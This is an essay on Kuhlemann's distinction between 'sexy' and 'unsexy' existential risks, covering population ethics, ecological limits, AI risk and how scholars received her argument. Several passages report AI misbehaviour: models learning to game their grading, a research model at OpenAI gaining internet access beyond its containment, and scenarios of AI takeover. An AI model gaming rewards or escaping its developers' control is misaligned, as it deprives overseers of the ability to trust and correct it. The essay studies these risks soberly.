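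An estimate of one in 1,000 should also carry less weight if few people have studied the scenarios behind it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Kemp and colleagues, who call the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored". In one model, carbon dioxide at 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, breaks up low clouds and adds another 8°C of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. The lack of research is a strong reason to fund more studies, but a much weaker reason to assume that their results will be alarming.

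### The same ethics favours large populations

Parfit's comparison depends on counting the lives that extinction would prevent. The simplest theory that does this is the total view, which values a population by adding up everyone's well-being. *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (Ord, 2014) compares 5 billion very happy people with 10 billion who are almost as happy. If each person's well-being is 10 in the first group and 9 in the second, the smaller group has the higher average, but its total is 50 billion and the larger group's is 90 billion. The larger group is therefore better on the total view.

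Anyone who ranks extinction first for this reason must therefore accept that a smaller population has some downside. Ord points out that campaigners speak casually of having a billion fewer people, though a billion is more than everyone who has ever lived in Britain and Ireland. He adds that extra people benefit others. A hammer helps one user, but billions of people can share a vaccine design or a song, so these goods are worth more in a larger population, which also has more people to create them. Ord concludes that nobody can tell whether the world has too few people without weighing these benefits against the harms.

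Kuhlemann wants to reverse population growth. In the EarthX programme she said that for everyone to live well, there would have to be "dramatically fewer" people. She accepted that some consumption is wasteful but stressed that much of it gives people dignity and comfort, which a large part of humanity lacks. How far people could consume less is a factual dispute, but her position also raises the question of whether it is better to have more good lives or fewer, better ones.

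Philosophers have not settled that question. The total view leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If a population is 1,000 times larger and each life is a hundredth as good, its total value is ten times as high, though many people would think it worse. Judging populations by average well-being avoids this but has other absurd results. In a world where most people suffer terribly, it implies that people should have children who would suffer slightly less. Ord knows of no philosopher who still defends the average view.

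Kuhlemann might prefer a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born lose nothing, so a smaller population involves no hidden harm. The lives that extinction would prevent don't count either, which removes most of the case for ranking extinction far above other disasters. This theory suits her whole argument best. Ord thinks that such views face devastating objections, and CSER's public lecture *Extinction Risk and Population Ethics* argued that the moral theory needed to treat extinction as nearly a matter of indifference is incoherent.

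The lecturer concluded that if extinction matters that much, the usual arguments for having fewer people become much harder to make. Yet in the abstract, the lecturer also promises a new and tentative argument for a smaller population, based on the overwhelming importance of extinction risk. One way to make such an argument is to ask how large a reduction in extinction risk would justify having fewer people. Suppose a policy leads to 5 billion fewer births over a century, humanity can otherwise expect 10 trillion future lives, and all lives are equally good. On the total view, the policy is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points.

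That low threshold gives Kuhlemann a way to argue with longtermists on their own terms. She would need evidence that a smaller population would make extinction less likely, perhaps by easing conflicts over food and water. Her opponents could reply that a smaller population would also have fewer scientists working on vaccines or AI safety. If that raised the risk of extinction more than the other effects lowered it, the same calculation would favour more births.

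### Could AI help with the ecological risks?

Some people put AI first because they hope it will solve other problems. Bostrom argued in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable despite its dangers, because it could advise on policy and help reduce other risks. Ord makes a broader case for technology. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve over the next two decades, but new cereals, fertilisers and irrigation raised harvests dramatically. Ord suggests that funding technologies such as cheap clean energy may be easier than preventing births.

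Kuhlemann answered this kind of optimism in the EarthX programme, though she was discussing farming rather than AI. She said that the earlier gains were the easy ones, and that improvements in yields were now tiny compared with the losses climate change could cause. She compared relying on technology that does not exist to jumping off a building and trusting God to help. She also called such reliance immoral, because children who had no say in the gamble would suffer if it failed.

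Kuhlemann's objection is strongest against people who would let ecological damage grow while they wait for a breakthrough, and weaker against those who fund work on both AI and ecological risks. Bostrom's argument also gives limited support to the budgets in dispute, which mostly pay for making AI safe. Using AI to repair ecological damage depends on people choosing to use it that way as well as on building it safely, and the behaviour Kuhlemann worries about may prevent that choice.

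### Is AI risk still speculative?

The contrast between speculative AI risk and present ecological harm is much weaker in 2026 than it was when Kuhlemann spoke in Gothenburg in 2017. A critic could reasonably have said then that nobody knew how to build machines capable of taking over, while overfishing and warming were already happening. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

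Even a distinguished expert's prediction is still a judgement, but OpenAI's experience this autumn provides evidence of a different kind. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The incident was far from a takeover, but it showed that a leading developer's containment could fail and that the developer thought the failure serious enough to interrupt its most valuable work.

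A person can accept all this and still doubt that AI should dominate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly, and think the speed of adaptation will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

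Kuhlemann could use their position to support her argument, because it makes AI look more like an unsexy risk and some of the remedies overlap. Food reserves, reliable local power and governments that can work together in an emergency would help after either an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure or a severe drought. But a donor who accepts Christiano's timetable might think that most such projects would finish too late.

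Evidence of ecological damage has also grown stronger. Scientists have identified nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits on pressures such as land clearance and fertiliser pollution. Exceeding them risks destabilising the conditions in which societies developed. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) found that humanity had crossed seven, most recently the boundary for ocean acidification. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2024* (2025) put that year's global temperature at about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth-century average, the highest on record.

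One year above 1.5°C does not mean that the long-term average has passed that level, and crossing a boundary raises the risk of harmful change without setting a date for it. Neither finding makes human extinction much more likely, but both support Kuhlemann's claim of urgency because much of the damage will be hard to reverse. AI is urgent because there may be little time to prevent something that has not happened yet.

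### If glamour drew the attention, is the risk less real?

Bostrom anticipated part of Kuhlemann's diagnosis. He suggested that people overestimate dangers that make good stories, partly because films and novels make those futures seem plausible. To correct for this "good-story bias", he recommended giving more credence to boring possibilities. His example was humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes. He thought a conventional war between people and robots extremely unlikely. Kuhlemann is similarly suspicious of dramatic scenarios, but she concludes that the neglected danger is slow ecological decline. Knowing that people favour good stories does not settle which neglected scenario deserves more credence.

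Bostrom also blamed the neglect of existential risk partly on the subject being "unavoidably interdisciplinary". Kuhlemann later gave almost the same explanation for the neglect of unsexy risks. By then existential risk had its own institutes and funders, so although crossing disciplines evidently makes a subject harder to establish, it did not keep existential risk neglected.

Probability theory can show how much a bias should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts with a 10% belief that a danger is serious, and thinks experts are four times as likely to be alarmed if it is serious than if it isn't. If the experts are alarmed, the person should raise the estimate to about 31%. Now suppose the person learns that the danger is so exciting that experts would have been alarmed either way. Their alarm is then worthless as evidence, and the estimate should return to 10%. It should not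 fall to zero, because the experts' bias is not evidence against the danger.

Discovering a bias would therefore justify giving less weight to surveys of AI researchers, and perhaps to Christiano's forecast. It would not change what happened at OpenAI in September, which people can assess without asking why AI became a popular subject. Similarly, if researchers avoid overpopulation because it is complex and awkward, their silence is poor evidence that it is harmless, but it is not evidence of danger either.

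## How have scholars of existential risk received and used the essay?

Existential-risk scholars received Kuhlemann's essay favourably. Some have adopted her distinction between sexy and unsexy risks, but few share her view that overpopulation is the most neglected danger. Others have criticised the field's attention to AI on similar grounds without citing her.

### A welcome from people who worked on AI

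Häggström and Rhodes wrote that many scenarios in the special issue's other papers were extreme and sometimes resembled science fiction. They called Kuhlemann's essay "an effective antidote" to the extent that such drama distracts people from slower emergencies already under way. They did not estimate how much people had been distracted, or suggest that anyone should work less on AI. Häggström's own paper in the issue was about how hard it would be to predict the goals of a superintelligent machine.

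AI came up in at least five of the issue's ten papers. In one of them, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argued that a very rapid machine takeover is implausible, and the editors accepted that this might make the AI catastrophes in three of the other papers less likely. Jebari and Lundborg's paper unexpectedly supports Kuhlemann, who argued that sudden risks get too much attention, by suggesting that AI might not be a sudden risk.

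CSER also lists Kuhlemann as one of 14 people who wrote the issue's paper on the long-term trajectories of civilisation, along with Häggström, Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The lead author was Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The paper describes four broad futures, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, is transformed by technology or spreads into space. It then examines how near-term events could affect which of these happens.

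Sandberg listed a challenge to "pronatalist/maximiser assumptions" first among the themes of the Gothenburg programme. These assumptions hold that people should aim for a very large population or for as much value as possible. He did not say who made the challenge, so it may or may not have come from Kuhlemann's talk. He also noted that people who hope only for a "modest" future still have reason to reduce existential risk, which broadens the case for the field's work.

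### The typology without the overpopulation

Beard and Torres (2024) appear to give the field's fullest discussion of the essay in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies up to 2020. They divide the field into three overlapping waves. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed human limits, shaped the first. The second grew with effective altruism and longtermism after 2009. Researchers in the third study how whole systems fail and hold a wider range of ethical views. Beard and Torres call Kuhlemann's essay "one notable starting point" for understanding why many third-wave researchers no longer aim to maximise future value.

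Beard and Torres say that they belong to the third wave themselves, and Torres also spoke at the Gothenburg workshop and wrote for the special issue. By their account, the change began before Kuhlemann's essay. Their early example is a 2014 paper in which Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined planetary boundaries with the study of catastrophic risk. Beard and Torres praise that paper for looking beyond "epistemically neat" scenarios, Kuhlemann's term for dangers with an obvious disciplinary home.

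Beard and Torres also quote passages that clarify the essay's argument. Kuhlemann thought the field had concentrated on very unlikely dangers that would be about as bad as possible. An unsexy risk could also end in extinction, but it has a high probability of ending in something less severe. Her examples include overpopulation, topsoil loss, overfishing, water scarcity, mass unemployment and unsustainable public finances. She blames the pursuit of economic growth as well as population growth.

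Kuhlemann thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because it would harm "living, breathing human beings", rather than because it would prevent future lives. Beard and Torres conclude that, on this view, existential catastrophes are no longer vastly worse than lesser ones.

In a hypothetical case, one danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, and another has a 20% chance of killing 5% of them. Each causes 82 million expected deaths, so someone who counts only living people should consider them equally serious. Someone who also counts 10 trillion future lives, and expects humanity to recover fully from the second danger, should consider the first about 1,200 times worse. "Collapses" is slightly too strong, since extinction would still kill more living people than any other disaster. But on Kuhlemann's view, a likely disaster can matter as much as an unlikely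 extinction.

Beard and Torres describe a test that ranks problems by how far their effects spread, how soon they will arrive and whether civilisation can avoid facing them. They say it ranks environmental and political problems above dangers that are "further off, speculative and avoidable". AI fits that description less well after this autumn's containment failure at OpenAI than it did in 2020, so the test would rank it far higher today.

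Cooke uses the typology more practically, in the primer that Nuño Sempere edited for effective altruists and forecasters. There, Cooke uses it to identify a possible source of error, alongside advice on accidents in complex organisations and on forecasting methods. Cooke concludes that evaluations of catastrophic risk "may be biased" towards sexy risks, which is more cautious than Kuhlemann's claim.

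Neither Cooke nor Beard and Torres argue that overpopulation deserves the place Kuhlemann gives it. Cooke reports that most of the field disagrees with her, and Beard and Torres mention it only as one of her examples. Population also gets little attention in the wider literature. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, describe a study that grouped the field's papers by the references they share. It found ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, and resilience and food security, but none on population, though there may still be individual papers on it. Cafaro, who builds on Kuhlemann's work on population, published his defence in a journal devoted to that subject.

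Kuhlemann attributes the neglect to complexity, bias and a failure of imagination, but scholars may also be wary of the subject's history. Beard and Torres describe two 1948 books, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, that warned of population growth and soil erosion while "dripping with racial prejudice". A researcher who knows that history might avoid the subject even if they understood slow or complicated dangers. That would explain the neglect without showing that Kuhlemann is wrong about the danger.

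### A parallel argument about method

Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint about AI in 2021, but they do not cite Kuhlemann in that paper or in the 2024 version, which appeared in the same anthology as Beard and Torres's chapter. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that it has dominated the field and that few people share its values. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes total utilitarians.

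Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach also distorts how researchers compare risks. To show that something is an existential risk, a researcher has to describe how it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. This is easier with AI because fewer facts constrain the story, whereas decades of climate data limit what a researcher can plausibly claim about warming. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction".

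Cremer and Kemp also reject Ord's distinction between direct risks and "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it themselves. Researchers usually call AI a direct risk, although the account of how it would cause extinction is far from complete, and Ord himself calls the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time.

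One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme might look fairly safe on its own. But if a nuclear war stopped it for a long time, the warming it had been suppressing would arrive quickly, while the survivors were least able to cope. Attributing all the resulting deaths to the war would miss part of the cause.

Estimates of volcanic risk depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's figure of one in 10,000 for this century with a figure of up to one in six from Cassidy and Mani, and cite the argument that underestimating the danger can deprive work on it of funding. Ord's figure is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe, while the other is the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. Both could be right if about one such eruption in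 1,700 led to an existential catastrophe. A government that saw only Ord's figure might still prepare too little for a large eruption.

Cremer and Kemp are more persuasive about the line between direct and indirect risks than about the priority given to AI. Most climate data concern harms far short of extinction, so anyone describing a path from warming to extinction also has to speculate. Good evidence of a smaller danger does not show that it outranks a larger, poorly understood one. They ask for a method of ranking risks that other researchers could repeat, which would be useful, but nobody knows whether it would raise or lower AI's ranking.

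Parts of Cremer and Kemp's argument would also raise problems for Kuhlemann. They say that forecasters reliably get population growth wrong despite knowing all the essential variables. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe will do serious harm. Kuhlemann, as Beard and Torres quote her, partly blames unsexy risks on people's opposition to "the kind of regulation of individual freedoms" that could address them. Her proposals for smaller families relied on contraception and persuasion, but a government that went further and restricted births would be taking the sort of emergency measure that Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to debate and approve first.

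### How people replied

Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant. Cremer and Kemp answer that it is an "ideal type", a general pattern like capitalism that no single case has to fit exactly. As evidence of its influence, they counted 1,046 citations by May 2021 for two of Bostrom's papers, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper offering a different framework. But Bostrom's papers had been out for eight and 19 years, and scholars often cite work they disagree with.

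Other reviewers said the community already held diverse views and welcomed criticism. One sympathetic reader agreed that the field defined its central terms poorly but doubted that better definitions would solve its main problems.

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some readers of the drafts had accused her and Kemp of bad intentions. She said that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend funders, and that she and Kemp had lost collaborators and friends over it. She did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and after publication one prominent reader offered to find money for more work of this kind. If such fears are common, the number of published critiques, or of citations of Kuhlemann, is a poor guide to how many scholars have doubts.

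The dispute led to calls for pluralism, meaning the use of several methods, value systems and disciplines. The *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* came out of a workshop that CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2023. Its signatories said that the field needed this diversity and had not yet achieved it. GCRI, Baum's institute, also published a statement supporting pluralism. In CSER (2024), researchers announced shared principles that mention deepening inequality and the species people have already wiped out, alongside threats to human survival.

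Some effective altruists found this too vague. One complained that praising pluralism wins easy applause, and asked its supporters to say which neglected ideas deserved another look and which did not. A defender replied that the statement was deliberately vague, to start a discussion. The complaint is fair when applied to overpopulation. A pluralist would let Kuhlemann make her case at a conference, but would not have to agree with her or fund research on population.

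Longtermists have also begun to question whether existential risk should come first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Bostrom's view that reducing it should be the only priority for altruists who value all periods of time equally. It argues that people can greatly improve the long-run future in other ways, and that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or very poor, with little in between. Kuhlemann shares the doubt, but her reason is that she is mainly concerned with people alive when disaster strikes. Someone persuaded by the longtermist argument might therefore fund work on political institutions and still do nothing about soil or fisheries.

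### Boring apocalypses and slow AI risk

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, presented the framework with 24 citations in a paper on "boring apocalypses". The paper appeared in the September 2018 issue of the journal *Futures*, two months before Kuhlemann's essay went online, so they were not responding to the published version. Maas was one of Kuhlemann's co-authors on the trajectories paper.

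Liu, Lauta and Maas divide a catastrophe into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. In Beard and Torres's example, these are a huge volcanic eruption, an agricultural system that can fail worldwide, and the loss of sunlight that connects them. If a society is fragile enough, a small shock may destroy it. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would then achieve little if social conflict or ecological collapse brought down the same society a few decades later.

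This approach suits dangers with mixed causes better than Kuhlemann's categories do. For example, the number of people who starved after an asteroid strike would depend partly on food reserves. Cooke warns readers that Kuhlemann's typology may seem incompatible with the models disaster researchers use, and recommends Liu, Lauta and Maas's paper, which applies such a model to existential risk. In 2025 Sundaram and Mani called Liu, Lauta and Maas's framework influential. They do not mention Kuhlemann in their history of the field, which follows Beard and Torres's three waves.

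Sundaram and Mani, however, find a clear example of the preference for sudden dangers that she described. A widely accepted definition of global catastrophic biological risks covers events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". They call this definition biased towards suddenness. Under it, an infection that slowly disabled a large part of humanity over 30 years might not count. They also mention research at CSER on whether chronic diseases that spread from person to person could qualify.

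AI can also cause harm slowly. Beard and Torres describe growing interest in "medium-term" risks, which arise as increasingly powerful AI systems interact with society. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes more sharply between decisive and accumulative AI risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

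Accumulative AI risk meets two of Kuhlemann's three criteria for an unsexy risk. Studying it requires economists, political scientists and security experts as well as computer scientists, and it builds up through changes that people may come to accept as normal. It only partly meets the third criterion, because AI is a technology but the damage grows through the choices of companies, voters and governments.

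An AI budget can therefore fund work on both kinds of risk. A project to stop a model from escaping its developer's control addresses a sexy risk. A project on how governments could fund themselves if AI replaced much of the taxpaying workforce addresses at least two of the unsexy risks on Kuhlemann's list, unemployment and unsustainable public finances. Counting every AI grant as money for sexy risks would overstate the imbalance she complained about.
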